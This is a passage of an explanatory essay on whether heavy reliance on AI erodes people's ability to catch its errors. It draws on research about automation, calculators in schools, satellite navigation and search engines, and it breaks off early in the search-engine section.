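# Will widespread use of AI strengthen or weaken society's ability to judge AI?

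## What judging an AI answer requires

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems such as ChatGPT answer questions, summarise documents, write letters and computer code, and give advice on anything from tax to back pain. By early 2026, at least 700 million people were using the leading systems every week, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a research review that more than 100 experts helped prepare for governments. These systems make mistakes, and their wrong answers read as fluently as their correct ones. A society that relies on them needs people, and institutions such as courts and newspapers, who can tell when an answer is wrong.

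Widespread use of AI could weaken or strengthen society's ability to judge it. People who leave work to AI may lose, or never gain, the knowledge they need to catch its errors. But they may also learn how it typically fails, and spend the time it saves them on checking its work. Engineers and psychologists were already debating this about automation in chemical plants and aircraft cockpits in the early 1980s.

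Judging AI involves three tasks. The first is telling whether a single answer is right, which takes knowledge of the subject or a way to look it up. The second is knowing when to rely on a system, which takes a fair idea of how often it has failed on similar questions. A person can have that without knowing the subject. For example, a patient who cannot read an X-ray can still learn how often the software misses a fracture. The third is weighing what companies and experts say about AI, where the difficulty often lies in how something was measured. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, publishes a much-quoted estimate of how long a task these systems can complete half the time. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis that found the tasks are only about a quarter as long when the required success rate is four times in five. A reader who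 misses the words "half the time" will overrate the system. Outsiders often cannot correct such errors themselves because, as Bengio and colleagues note, what developers know about their own products remains largely proprietary.

### Offloading, skill and trust

Psychologists call handing over mental work cognitive offloading. In *Cognitive Offloading*, Risko and Gilbert (2016) defined it as physical action that changes a task so that it demands less thought. This includes both tilting one's head to look at a rotated picture and setting a reminder on a phone. In discussions of AI, the term usually means using something outside the head, such as a note, a device or another person, to reduce the mental work in a task.

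Whether offloading work to AI does harm depends largely on which part of the work a person hands over. Maier, Schwabe and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Against Deskilling*, contrast a learner who asks a chatbot how to approach a problem, and so keeps the practice, with one who asks for the complete answer and loses it. A user who hands over the whole job can still ask whether the result is any good. Greengrass (2026), in *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support*, uses the term "metacognitive offloading" for doctors who stop asking that question as well. This kind of offloading is more worrying for people's ability to judge AI.

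Deskilling is losing a skill through lack of practice. Never-skilling is failing to acquire one because a tool did the work during the learning period. Quinn (2026), in *AI In Dental Education*, takes both terms from an article on medical training in *Nature Medicine* and explains that never-skilling leaves learners very vulnerable to an AI's fabrications, because a student who never learned to read the X-ray can't check a plausible answer against their own reading. A dentist who is out of practice still has some knowledge to check it against. Quinn also describes mis-skilling, in which learners absorb the AI's errors as if they were knowledge. Those errors are especially hard to find later because the learner now uses them to judge what is correct.

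Error detection means noticing that a tool's output is wrong. Researchers usually measure unaided performance, which is how well a person does the task without the tool. Unaided performance does not necessarily show how well the person detects errors. Someone who can no longer write a letter in French may still notice that a machine translation has turned an acceptance into a refusal, while a fluent writer may miss the error because they did not check the translation.

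Whether people check an AI's answer depends partly on calibration, the match between how confident they are and how often they are right. A person who feels 60% sure of each of a hundred answers and gets sixty right is well calibrated, though not very knowledgeable, and will know to look things up. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output despite available evidence that it is wrong, makes people less likely to check. Greengrass describes two forms of it. People may miss a problem because no alert appeared, or drop their own correct judgement because the system advised otherwise.

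Checking whether an answer is right also takes time, effort and knowledge, and the amount varies enormously. A wrong street address becomes obvious on arrival, whereas checking a summary of a long contract means reading the contract. Even a little extra work can affect whether people correct an AI. In the experiment behind *Bias in the Loop* (2025), people reviewed labels that an AI had suggested, and they were less likely to revise them when they had to supply the correction. Bengio and colleagues report that the experiment had 2,784 participants and that those with a favourable attitude to AI also corrected fewer of its errors.

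### How many errors get through

A short formula ties these ideas together. Let *e* be the AI's error rate, *c* the chance that the user checks an answer, and *d* the chance that a check finds the error if there is one. A user catches an error only by checking and by checking well, so the share of errors caught is *c × d*, and the rest get through:

share of answers that are wrong and accepted = *e* × (1 − *c* × *d*)

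Automation bias lowers *c*, which is also lower when checking takes a lot of time or effort. Deskilling and never-skilling lower *d*. The invented numbers below show how a change in one part can offset a change in another.

| Per 1,000 answers | *e* | *c* | *d* | Wrong | Caught | Wrong and accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker AI, careful users | 10% | 50% | 80% | 100 | 40 | 60 |
| Stronger AI, careless users | 2% | 10% | 50% | 20 | 1 | 19 |
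| Stronger AI, careful users | 2% | 50% | 80% | 20 | 8 | 12 |

The careless users catch 5% of errors, compared with 40% for the careful users. But the stronger AI they use makes so few errors that they accept less than a third as many wrong answers as the careful users of the weaker AI. Even with such poor checking, they would accept fewer than 60 errors per 1,000 answers from any AI with an error rate below about 6.3%. So people can get much worse at judging AI while accepting fewer of its mistakes, and someone who cares only about the number of mistakes accepted may reasonably welcome that.

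However, the formula counts a misspelt name and a fatal dose as one error each. If progress removes mostly the common, harmless mistakes, and serious ones stay at one per 1,000 answers, careful users accept 0.6 serious errors per 1,000 answers and careless users accept 0.95, over 50% more. Better average accuracy then doesn't reduce the number of serious errors users accept, which depends only on *c* and *d*.

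Deliberate errors are worse still. Someone who tampers with a system, or slants its answers for money, chooses the question and the moment, so the average error rate doesn't measure the danger. If a planted falsehood gets past a careful user 60% of the time and a careless user 95% of the time, the gap widens when several people check it. Suppose ten people receive the same falsehood and check it independently, and any of them can raise the alarm. The chance that nobody notices is about 0.6% (0.6^10) if they are careful and about 60% (0.95^10) if they are careless. Much of a society's protection comes from other people noticing errors, and that protection is the first to be lost when users become careless.

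Poor checking also gives users worse evidence about when to rely on an AI. Out of 1,000 answers from the weaker AI, careful users check 500 and find 40 errors, which suggests an error rate of 8%, close to the true 10%. The careless users check 100 answers from the stronger AI and find one error, which suggests a rate of 1%, half the true rate. This estimate rests on a single error. If the AI's error rate then doubled, they could expect to find two errors instead of one, and would probably attribute the difference to chance.

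The formula assumes that users check right and wrong answers equally often, so a user with a good sense of where the AI tends to fail will do better than it predicts. It also assumes that users reject every answer in which they find an error, but the people in *Bias in the Loop* may not always have done so when fixing a label took extra work. Finally, it leaves out the harm done when users reject correct answers. Margondai and colleagues cite a study in which radiologists gained nothing on average from an AI's predictions, partly because they gave the predictions too little weight.

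The most important omission may be that a fall in *e* probably causes *c* to fall. In a field experiment that Margondai and colleagues also cite, recruiters with a high-quality AI read résumés less carefully and performed worse than recruiters whose AI was deliberately imperfect. If this holds widely, we should expect a very good AI to produce careless users like those in the table.

### Practice or management

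People who supervise an automated system can lose the skills they need to take over from it. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) describes this problem in industrial plants where a computer ran the process and a human operator stood by in case something went wrong. Designers automated what they could and left operators the rest, which tended to be the hard part, but operators got no practice while the computer ran the plant. An experienced operator brings a process to a new level smoothly, with few actions, but after long enough spent only watching, the same person overshoots and corrects like a beginner. Operators also lose knowledge, because people quickly recall only what they use often, and because they learn how a plant behaves by acting on it and seeing what happens. Yet operators usually have to take over when the plant is behaving oddly, which requires more skill than normal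 running.

Bainbridge was no more hopeful about people watching for faults. Even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention on a display for more than about half an hour if almost nothing happens on it. Keeping a log does not solve this, since operators can write down numbers without noticing what they are. An alarm can detect faults, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Bainbridge wrote that "the human monitor has been given an impossible task" when a computer has the job because it decides faster and on more factors than a person could. The person cannot check the computer's decisions as it makes them, only whether they look acceptable.

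Bainbridge also reported a concern that the first automated plants, which were monitored by former manual operators, relied on skills that later operators could not be expected to have. Medicine began calling this problem never-skilling four decades later. The remedies she discussed included a short period of hands-on control in every shift and practice on simulators. She also thought that the most reliable systems, where people rarely need to step in, might need the most spending on training. *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30*, a review of three fields that depend heavily on technology, concluded that the ironies remained even though machines had become faster and more reliable.

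In Bainbridge's view, people need practice to maintain their judgement. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) extend this point to chatbots in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*. They argue from their trials that AI help displaces the practice through which people develop lasting competence.

The philosopher Andy Clark starts by observing that people have always thought with things outside their heads. In 1998 he and David Chalmers proposed the extended mind thesis, which holds that such things can be part of a person's mind. In their example, as retold in *Shedding Light on the Extended Mind*, two people want to visit the Museum of Modern Art in New York. Inga remembers that it is on 53rd Street. Otto, whose memory is damaged, looks up the address in his notebook. Clark and Chalmers held that Otto believes the museum is on 53rd Street just as Inga does,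 but that his belief is stored on paper.

According to the summary in *Doom Researching* (2026), Clark's 2025 article on extending minds with generative AI argues that AI systems can in principle become working parts of a person's thinking. He says this calls for "extended cognitive hygiene", meaning critical habits that ensure the thinking people hand over to AI adds to their own rather than degrading it. On this view, people can remedy bad offloading by learning to manage the tools better.

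One difficulty is that Otto does not fact-check his notebook. Automatic trust was among the original conditions for counting something as part of the mind, but Margondai and colleagues point out that it is the wrong attitude to take toward a language model. A person who uses a model well consults it as they would an adviser. Clark's hygiene can be read as accepting this. But good habits mainly raise *c*, the chance that people check. A user who checks every answer but cannot recognise an error will still accept every answer.

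The two positions differ on where *d* comes from. If people can recognise an AI's errors only in work they regularly do themselves, Bainbridge is right and hygiene will not be enough. If they can use tools to check answers as well as to think, by looking up the source or asking a second system that does not make the same mistakes, Clark's view holds even if they lose a fair amount of skill. Margondai and colleagues lean towards Bainbridge, treating checking output as a skill that itself fades without practice, though they call the evidence on skill loss from AI unresolved.

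Some evidence suggests that people can learn to manage their own use of AI. In an online experiment by Maier and colleagues, 704 people worked on fractions. Most practised with an AI assistant that gave full solutions only on request, and then everyone took a test without it. Some saw messages between problems telling them how much help they had requested and what that meant for their learning. These messages cut the odds of asking for a complete answer by about half and raised the odds of success on the test by about half. Offering extra points for using less help had no detectable effect. These results support Clark on unaided skill, but the experiment covered only fractions and did not test whether participants could spot a wrong answer from the AI.

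Evidence on older technologies is also somewhat reassuring. Margondai and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 57 studies, covering over 400,000 older adults, in which those who used more technology had a substantially lower risk of cognitive impairment. This may be because people in good cognitive health are more likely to take up new devices.

Bengio and colleagues call the research on AI use, offloading and critical thinking "nascent". One study they describe, with 666 participants, linked heavier use of AI tools to lower critical thinking scores, but participants rated themselves. Little research follows the same people over long periods, so nobody yet knows whether the changes found in short studies are lasting or a temporary adjustment to a new tool. Some researchers fear that declining skills will leave people unable to oversee AI in critical sectors, and that the damage could spread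 through economic and political systems. Bengio and colleagues call these wider effects "highly speculative" and note that methods for detecting them are lacking. Independent researchers also have limited access to records of how people use chatbots, and without these records they can hardly estimate *c*, the share of answers that anyone checks.

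## Calculators in schools

People who think worries about AI are overblown often compare it to the pocket calculator, which schools adopted without any obvious collapse in arithmetic skills. Researchers have tested whether pupils can still calculate without one and whether users notice when one is wrong. The results are much more reassuring on the first question than on the second.

Canon announced the first production handheld calculator in April 1970, according to *Who Is Being Sensible About Calculators?* (Foxman and Duffin, 1997), and by 1978 most English examination boards allowed calculators in at least some mathematics papers for 16-year-olds. In the United States, the National Council of Teachers of Mathematics endorsed calculators in 1974 and by 1989 recommended them from kindergarten. Supporters thought calculators would free children to work on harder problems. In *Educators Adding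 Up Benefits of Calculators* (Los Angeles Times, 1987), a teacher said her fourth-graders would have missed the point of an exercise with a restaurant menu if they had had to add the long list of prices on paper.

Critics feared that children would depend too much on calculators, especially if they had not yet memorised facts such as 6 × 7. *Computation Skills, Calculators, and Achievement Gaps* (Loveless, 2004) describes a further worry that children who only push buttons may never understand how numbers work, which would be never-skilling.

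### Arithmetic with and without the calculator

Two large reviews pooled the classroom experiments. *Model for meta-analysis of research in education* (Hembree, 1984) combined 79 research reports, and Hembree and Donald Dessart published the results in a journal in 1986. The experiments compared pupils who used calculators in lessons with pupils who learned the same material without them. Some experiments allowed all pupils to use calculators in the test that followed, and others allowed none to.

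Average pupils who used calculators alongside traditional teaching ended up with better pencil-and-paper skills, both in basic arithmetic and in problem solving. Calculator use made no difference to how well the strongest and weakest pupils worked without one. The one exception Hembree found was in Grade 4 (ages nine to ten), where sustained calculator use appeared to damage basic skills. Children of that age are still learning arithmetic, so calculators may have displaced practice they needed. The result could also be due to chance, since it was one bad result among many comparisons. There were too few studies of the youngest children to show whether they would have fared worse.

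Ellington's review of 54 studies followed in 2003. Margondai and colleagues cite both reviews as evidence that calculators improved pupils' skills. For sums done without a calculator, "no harm" seems a safer summary. Loveless reports that in thirteen studies that allowed calculators in the computation test, pupils who had learned with them scored 0.43 standard deviations higher on average. If scores follow a bell curve, the typical calculator user scored higher than about two-thirds of the comparison group. In fifteen studies that tested computation without calculators, the difference was 0.03, statistically indistinguishable from zero. A school system that tested pupils only with calculators would have seen the gain but not found out whether their unaided skill had changed.

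Ellington had little evidence on young children either, because fewer than a fifth of the studies included pupils in Grade 4 or below. Ellington advised using calculators in the early grades only for experimenting and developing concepts.

### Why calculators did so little harm

One likely reason is that schools taught arithmetic first. A 1979 American review, summarised by Foxman and Duffin, concluded that calculators did not harm written calculation if pupils had already learned the basics. Another is that some tests restricted calculators. England withdrew them from some national test papers in the 1990s, and the main US national assessment allowed them on only 35% to 40% of its Grade 4 questions. When pupils expect to sit a paper without a calculator, they and their teachers have a reason to keep up arithmetic practice.

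Another explanation is that many pupils hardly used calculators, so we can't give schools much credit for managing their use. An international study at the start of the 1980s found that calculators had made a negligible difference to mathematics teaching in the 19 participating countries. Even in 1990, teachers reported that 47% of American fourth-graders and 22% of eighth-graders were never asked to use a calculator in mathematics class, according to *Calculators and Computers*, from the US National Center for Education Statistics.

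From 1986, an English project gave children calculators from the age of six and did not teach them the standard written methods of arithmetic. Foxman and Duffin report that many of these children met decimals and negative numbers much earlier than usual, and that their mental arithmetic developed alongside their use of calculators. Duffin evaluated the project herself, and it had no comparison groups, but a similar Australian project that did have them produced very similar results. Teachers in these projects had support that an ordinary school would not get, so the approach might not work as well elsewhere.

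Written methods may matter less than whether children keep doing mental arithmetic. *Improving Mathematics in Key Stages Two and Three* (Hodgen, Foster and colleagues, 2018) reviewed 66 meta-analyses on mathematics teaching. It concludes that calculators can be very effective for developing non-calculator skills when teachers combine them with mental and other methods, in a passage reproduced in the Research School Network's *From soundbite to sound practice*. Pupils taught this way are likely to use calculators less and to use them better.

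American results look worse for the 1990s, when the curriculum itself moved away from arithmetic. In 1989 the teachers' council recommended less emphasis on pencil-and-paper computation, and by 2000 all but two states had modelled their standards on its advice. Loveless tracked questions that a national sample of pupils answered without calculators. Scores rose in the 1980s, then fell in the 1990s in every area except percentages. Among 17-year-olds, the average share of correct answers on fractions rose from 66.9% in 1982 to 75.8% in 1990, then fell to 55.5% in 1999.

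That last figure rests on only three questions, and nobody can separate the effect of calculators from the rest of the reform. But the classroom experiments could not have detected a loss of this kind, because both groups of pupils studied the same curriculum. They show that adding calculators to arithmetic lessons did little harm, but they provide much less evidence about what happens when schools teach less arithmetic because a machine can do it.

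### When the calculator is wrong

Researchers have programmed calculators to give wrong answers, to see whether people notice. Reys and colleagues did this in 1984, and Glasgow and Reys in 1998. *When calculators lie* (LaCour, Cantú and Davis, 2019) reports three such studies with 482 American undergraduates.

The students believed they were helping to test a tutoring program. They worked through problems with an on-screen calculator, and some students' calculators gave wrong answers to certain problems. In the first study, these calculators added 15% to two answers. The researchers counted a student as suspicious if they retyped the whole sum, or ignored the display and entered the right answer. When the calculator worked properly, almost nobody retyped anything.

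Very few students caught the 15% errors, and only 4 of the 120 who had the faulty calculator reported any suspicion at the end. The researchers then tried larger errors in pilot runs, and suspicion rose substantially only when they added 120%. They used that figure in the second and third studies, along with an answer that had the wrong sign and another that was impossibly large. In the third study they also offered good performers a chance to win a $5 gift card.

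| Problem | Correct answer | Calculator showed | Students who noticed | Students who noticed, with a prize on offer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1994 − 1942 | 52 | 60 | 21% | not tested |
| 6,766 ÷ 12 | 563.83 | 648 | 7% | not tested |
| 1994 − 1942 | 52 | 114 | 61% | 55% |
| 6,766 ÷ 12 | 563.83 | about 1,240 | 15% | 30% |
| −9 × −7 | 63 | −63 | 58% | 39% |
| 0.5 × 0.9 | 0.45 | 3.45 | 26% | 38% |

These percentages cover only students who used the calculator on the problem. They are based on the paper's counts, which do not match two of its printed percentages for the third study. When no prize was offered, about three-quarters of students accepted 3.45, even though half of 0.9 cannot be more than 0.9.

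Familiar settings made students much more likely to suspect a wrong answer when the error was large. Half the students saw the first problem as a bare subtraction, and the other half had to work out the age in 1994 of their grandmother, born in 1942. In the second study, the familiar wording raised the odds of suspicion about eightfold. A student with no sense of whether 114 is a reasonable difference still knows that it is an odd age for a grandmother born in 1942. Across the three studies, bigger errors made no clear difference unless the problem had a familiar setting.

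In all three studies, students who were better with numbers were more likely to notice wrong answers. In the second, each extra correct answer on a 28-question numeracy test was associated with roughly 13% higher odds of suspecting the two enlarged answers. These students were no less likely to use the calculator, but they were better at recognising when it was wrong. This fits Bainbridge's view that people need skill to supervise a machine. However, the researchers could not assign students to be good at mathematics, so something else about those students may explain the difference.

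Delaying the calculator's answers by four seconds had no detectable effect, and neither did the prize, even though students who could win one scored higher on the numeracy questions. They were evidently trying harder, but it doesn't seem to have occurred to many of them to check the calculator.

The studies may understate how many students had doubts, since a student who thought an answer looked odd but moved on would count as having none. They also don't compare the students with people who grew up without calculators. So they show that users are poor at catching a calculator's errors, but not that calculators made them worse at it.

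### Estimation as a cheap check

A check that takes a few seconds would have caught most of these errors. Suppose someone wants 38 × 52 and the display shows 19,760. Rounding gives 40 × 50, which is 2,000, so the displayed answer is about ten times too large. The correct answer is 1,976, and the user probably typed 380 instead of 38.

Estimation misses small errors. If a user types 38 × 53 instead of 38 × 52, the calculator shows 2,014, which is close to the estimate of 2,000. Checking the last digit reveals the mistake, because 8 × 2 is 16 and so the answer to 38 × 52 must end in 6. The same check shows that the 60 in the first study is wrong, because 1994 − 1942 has to end in 2. In the division problem, the answer can't be 648, because 6,766 is less than 7,200, and 7,200 ÷ 12 is 600.

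These checks need far less skill than the calculation. Someone who has forgotten long multiplication can still do them with a few times tables and an understanding of place value. This supports Clark's view that people can hand over work and still manage the tool well. But they have to remember to check, and LaCour and colleagues cite research in which students almost never estimated an answer before calculating. Schools can teach the habit. Education Business, reporting on the review by Hodgen and colleagues, suggests that pupils learn to estimate tricky calculations before working them out exactly on a calculator.

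### Is AI just another calculator?

The calculator is a reassuring precedent because its task is narrow, its answers are almost always correct, and users can check them by estimation.

Schools could teach times tables first and hand out calculators later because a calculator does only one part of the work. A pupil with a calculator still has to decide what to type, whereas a chatbot can read the problem, choose the method, do the sum and write the explanation. Margondai and colleagues suggest that this may be why AI's effects differ from those of earlier tools, which took over storage and calculation, while generative AI can also take over the composition of thought. They present this as a hypothesis with limited support so far. Schools can still hold exams without AI, but it is much harder to decide which basics to teach first when the tool can do nearly all of them.

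Because a chatbot takes on a wider task than a calculator, a good one can also catch mistakes in the method, which a calculator cannot. LaCour and colleagues asked students to simplify −5.25², and in the second study only 7 of 120 got it right. Most multiplied 5.25 by itself and then wrongly decided that the minus signs cancelled. The calculator gave the correct product but could not help with the sign.

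The second difference is reliability. Mistakes with a calculator nearly always come from the user pressing a wrong key or using a wrong method. The machine is so dependable that people lose very little by trusting it, even if they would miss most of its errors. A chatbot that passes a sum to a calculator program can be just as dependable on that sum, but it may be wrong about an obscure date. Margondai and colleagues cite a theoretical argument that some errors on rare facts are unavoidable for certain language models, and a 2024 study in which models' stated confidence was mostly between 80% and 100% whether or not they were right. If this is still true of newer models, users can't tell from a chatbot's stated confidence which answers need checking.

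Estimation can catch some of a chatbot's errors. If it says that a 38-seat coach carried 19,760 people in 52 trips, a rough answer of 2,000 exposes the error just as it would on a calculator. Other errors are easy to find in other ways, such as running a short program and seeing it crash. But rounding can't expose an invented court ruling or a wrong claim about whether two medicines are safe together. The closest substitute is some knowledge of law or medicine, which people who ask a chatbot such questions often lack.

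## Satellite navigation

Drivers who rely on satellite navigation in a strange town lack the knowledge to check its directions. The device works out its position from satellite signals, finds a route on a digital map and announces each turn. Most people call it GPS, after the Global Positioning System, the American satellite network. Psychologists have found a small negative link between GPS use and people's own sense of where they are. Much less research covers whether drivers notice bad directions, and some of the best-known evidence comes from accidents.

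### Following turns and knowing the map

People can find their way without a device by learning a series of moves, such as left at the church and then second right. Psychologists call this a stimulus-response strategy, because each sight triggers an action. People can also build a mental map by learning where places lie in relation to one another. *Habitual use of GPS negatively impacts spatial memory during self-guided navigation* (Dahmani and Bohbot, 2020) explains that learned moves depend on the caudate nucleus, a part of the brain involved in habits. Mental maps depend on the hippocampus, which also supports memory for events. Following a device's instructions resembles learning a series of moves. *The Contribution of Spatially Tuned Brain Cells to Human Navigation Performance* (2026) points out that people reading a paper map had to keep comparing it with the streets around them, and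 that arrows and voice commands largely remove that need.

Suppose a driver wants a station two miles north of home, but the device has picked one of the same name far to the south. If the driver knows the station is to the north, they will realise within a few streets that the car is heading the wrong way. A driver who only follows the turns has nothing to check them against, since a left turn is as plausible as a right, and can't notice the mistake until the road stops looking normal.

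### Fifty drivers in Montreal

Dahmani and Bohbot studied 50 adults, aged 27.6 on average, who drove at least four days a week in Montreal. The researchers estimated each person's lifetime hours of GPS use, then tested them without GPS in two virtual mazes surrounded by landmarks such as mountains and trees.

In the first maze, twelve paths led out from a centre. Participants saw the paths in pairs and learned which one in each pair hid an object. The researchers then paired the paths differently. Participants who had learned to go left on seeing the pyramids now tended to go wrong, but those who had learned where the path lay relative to the pyramids could still find it. In the second maze, participants collected objects from four paths and then had to find the four they had not visited. Afterwards they drew a map of the maze and described the landmarks they had noticed.

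People with more hours of GPS use did slightly worse on several measures. The correlation was −0.22 with scores on the first trial after the paths were paired differently, −0.22 with map drawing and −0.26 with the number of landmarks noticed. A correlation of −0.22 means GPS hours account for about 5% of the variation between people. Heavy users learned both mazes about as quickly as everyone else.

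The researchers had predicted that heavy users would do worse, so they used one-sided statistical tests, which are easier to pass. With the usual two-sided calculation, the plausible range for a correlation of −0.22 among 50 people is about −0.47 to +0.06. These results alone therefore can't rule out that there was no link.

About three years later, the researchers invited everyone back, which they had not originally planned to do. Many participants had moved away or could not be reached, and only 13 returned. Those who had used GPS more in the meantime tended to have declined more. The correlation between hours of GPS use and change in map drawing was −0.52, after adjusting for people's first scores and earlier GPS use. The correlation was −0.68 on the second trial with the new pairs, but 0.05 on the first.

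The follow-up is useful because it compares people with their own earlier scores, so the decline among heavy GPS users can't just mean they were always worse navigators. But people chose how much to use GPS, and something else may have affected both their use and their scores. With only 13 people, one or two unusual participants can also create a strong correlation. Dahmani and Bohbot caution against strong conclusions.

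The paper argues that GPS use probably caused the decline, rather than the other way round, but its case against reverse causation is weak. The argument is that if people used GPS to make up for poor navigation, heavy users should have rated their own sense of direction lower, and they did not. This works only if people know how well they navigate. In this study, self-ratings had no detectable link with performance in the second maze, and people who rated themselves highly did worse on some trials in the first. In the follow-up, the correlation between GPS hours and change in self-rating could plausibly have been anywhere from −0.92 to 0.98, which covers almost every possible value.

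### Knowing a route and having a sense of direction

A review by Miola, Muffato and colleagues (2024), in *GPS use and navigation ability*, covered 23 studies and pooled results from 18 of them.

| What researchers measured | Correlation with GPS use | Plausible range (95%) |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of a particular place, such as drawing a map of it | −0.18 | −0.28 to −0.08 |
| Self-rated sense of direction | −0.25 | −0.39 to −0.12 |
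| Success at finding the way, mostly with the device on | +0.07 | −0.28 to +0.41 |

These effects are small. If both GPS use and knowledge of a place follow bell curves, a correlation of −0.18 means that about 56% of people with above-average GPS use have below-average knowledge, compared with 50% if there were no link.

Someone can know a route poorly without having lost any skill. In one of the experiments, people walked six routes. Some used GPS, and others walked unaided after a guide had shown them the way. The GPS users later drew the routes less accurately, but they may have paid less attention on those walks and might have learned the routes well without the device.

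The experiments on knowledge of a place also disagree. Six compared GPS with other ways of getting around, and GPS users did worse in two, better in two and about the same in two. In one of the two where they did better, they could still use the device during the test. All five studies that compared people by how much they used GPS or looked at its map found that heavier users knew less. These five studies provide the most consistent evidence, but they are poor at separating cause from effect.

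A weaker general sense of direction would be better evidence of a lasting loss, but the studies of it relied on people's ratings of themselves. People who think they get lost easily also have an obvious reason to use GPS. Miola and colleagues suspect that poor navigators use GPS more and lose further skill as a result. *How is GPS used?* (Topete, He and colleagues, 2024) studied 249 people and found that those who felt more dependent on GPS navigated worse and were more anxious about finding their way. People also adjusted their use to their own ability and to how well they knew the area, as we would expect if poor navigation leads to GPS use.

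Assigning people to use GPS for several years would be the best way to settle the question. In the closest study in the review, participants spent around three hours a week for three months wearing smart glasses that displayed GPS directions. The study found no significant effect on how well they navigated. But three months may be too short, and Miola and colleagues judged the study to be at high risk of bias. They rated about 69% of all the studies in the review as having moderate or high risk.

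Most of the navigation experiments tested people while they were using GPS, so they provide little evidence of how well people navigate without it. PsyPost's *Playing video games linked to enhanced wayfinding abilities* describes a study that came closer to testing this and found no link between people's GPS use and their skill at navigating new places with a map.

Newer evidence on older drivers is fairly reassuring. *GPS navigation assistance is associated with driving mobility in older drivers* (Morrissey, Jeffs and colleagues, 2025) studied 895 people in the UK with an average age of 71. More frequent GPS users rated their own orientation lower, but they did no worse on objective tests of orientation and memory. Among people with weaker orientation scores, GPS users drove about 6,400 miles a year and non-users about 5,000, so GPS may have helped some of them stay mobile.

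Morrissey and colleagues suggest that these drivers may have developed their navigation skills before GPS became common, much as pupils who learned arithmetic first could use calculators without losing it. If so, we can learn little from the results about the people at risk of never-skilling, who have had GPS since they first travelled alone.

The way people use GPS may matter as well. In *Development of a self-report measure of GPS uses* (2024), Miola and colleagues found that people who used GPS to orient themselves did better on a map task, although they also felt more dependent on GPS. *Get the unbalance right* (2026) cites evidence that systems designed to teach users a mental map can help them navigate while preserving their spatial knowledge. This fits Clark's view that people can learn to manage a tool well, though drivers in a hurry may prefer simply being told where to turn.

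### When the directions are wrong

Drivers who know an area can better judge a navigation system's instructions. *Interaction Weaknesses of Personal Navigation Devices* (Hipp, Schaub and colleagues, 2010) cites research in which drivers trusted the system more and themselves less when their surroundings were less familiar. People may therefore accept an instruction in an unfamiliar area that they would reject near home.

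Even people who know the way may not use that knowledge. In *Feedback and Direction Sources Influence Navigation Decision Making on Experienced Routes* (2019), participants learned routes and later received directions along them. They consistently followed the directions unless they got feedback. Yet people who had to rely on memory did at least as well as those given correct directions. Participants seem to have underestimated how well they knew the routes.

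Trust in GPS is also widespread. Dickerson (2020), in *Use of GPS for Older Adults to Decrease Driving Risk*, asked 89 older drivers about the device after test drives. Ninety-one per cent agreed that its directions were trustworthy, and only two people reported that it had been wrong. Drivers who have not seen GPS make a mistake have little reason to watch for one.

Lin, Kuehl and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding "Death by GPS"*, studied serious incidents involving satellite navigation. No official body they contacted kept a record of such incidents, so they searched a news database for English-language reports published from 2010 onwards. They found 408 relevant articles, removed opinion columns and duplicate reports, and kept 158 that each described a different incident. Two researchers trained in both geography and computer science then classified what had happened and why.

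Fifty-two people died in the 158 incidents. Ninety of the incidents were crashes, 51 of which involved a single vehicle. In another 31, drivers got stuck or stranded. The rest were 25 long detours, 7 cases of driving on the wrong side of the road and 5 of trespassing.

Some of these mistakes would have been obvious to anyone with even a rough mental map. One person in Belgium set out for a nearby railway station and ended up in Croatia. A group of skiers heading for La Plagne in the Alps arrived in Plagne, a town 715 km away.

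But a mental map would not have prevented most of the crashes. In 64 of the about 120 incidents where news reports gave enough detail to identify a technological cause, the device's map had missing or wrong information about a road, such as its surface or the height of a bridge. A driver can know exactly where a bridge is and still need to read the sign to find out whether their lorry will fit under it.

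Not all 158 incidents were failures to spot a wrong instruction. Distraction played a part in 21 of the fatal incidents. One driver killed a cyclist while zooming in on the map, which could have happened even if every instruction was correct. The 52 deaths therefore include some that bad directions may not have caused.

The collection can't give an accident rate either, because Lin and colleagues did not know how many trips people made with GPS. They also did not know what share of incidents reached the news. Journalists may favour deaths and strange stories, and some fatal crashes leave no witness to say that the driver was following a device. When a driver notices a bad instruction and ignores it, there is usually nothing to report. Researchers would need to count those cases too to estimate how often people catch GPS errors.

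The same problem affects comparisons between groups. Where the reports showed whether a driver was local, 78% of incidents involved visitors. Visitors may be worse at spotting errors, but people also probably use GPS more when they are away from home. If visitors also made 78% of GPS trips, they would face the same risk per trip as locals.

### What the road reveals

Checking GPS directions may be harder than checking a calculator by rounding. Drivers need a mental map to recognise a wrong direction, and they stop building one when they only follow turns. The nearest equivalent to rounding is to look at the whole route before setting off. The Belgian driver would have needed only a vague idea of how far away the station was to see that Croatia was too far.

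Drivers who skip this check usually discover their mistake anyway. The tarmac turns to mud, the road signs change language, or the station isn't there. Noticing this takes no navigational skill, and most of the time the mistake wastes only fuel and time. It becomes dangerous when the evidence comes too late. In Herisau, Switzerland, cars and delivery vehicles keep getting stranded on a steep gravel road that is closed to traffic, according to the Swiss National Science Foundation's *Preventing GPS-caused traffic chaos*. One Canadian couple in Lin and colleagues' collection chose the "shortest path" option and followed a little-maintained road into rural Nevada. They were stranded for 49 days, and the husband died.

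However, drivers don't discover every error by following the directions. If the device picks a route that takes ten minutes longer than necessary, the driver still arrives at the right address, and only someone who knows a faster route will notice.

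## Search engines

People use search engines such as Google to catch mistakes in other sources, as well as to get answers. A majority of internet users say they check facts online at least once a day, according to *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity* (Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues, 2023). People who follow bad directions usually discover the mistake along the way, but readers of a false news story may never do so, and those who doubt it have to look it up.

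The evidence that search engines harm memory, an early worry, is weaker than its fame suggests. Researchers have found more consistent signs that searching makes people overrate their own knowledge. In five experiments, searching online about false news stories made people more likely to believe them.

### Remembering what you can look up

In 2011 the psychologist Betsy Sparrow and two colleagues published experiments on what they called Google effects on memory. In one, people read 40 trivia statements, such as that an ostrich's eye is bigger than its brain, and typed them into a computer. Half believed the computer would save the statements and half that it would erase them. When tested afterward, people who expected the statements to be erased recalled about 30% of them, compared with about 20% for people who expected them to be saved.

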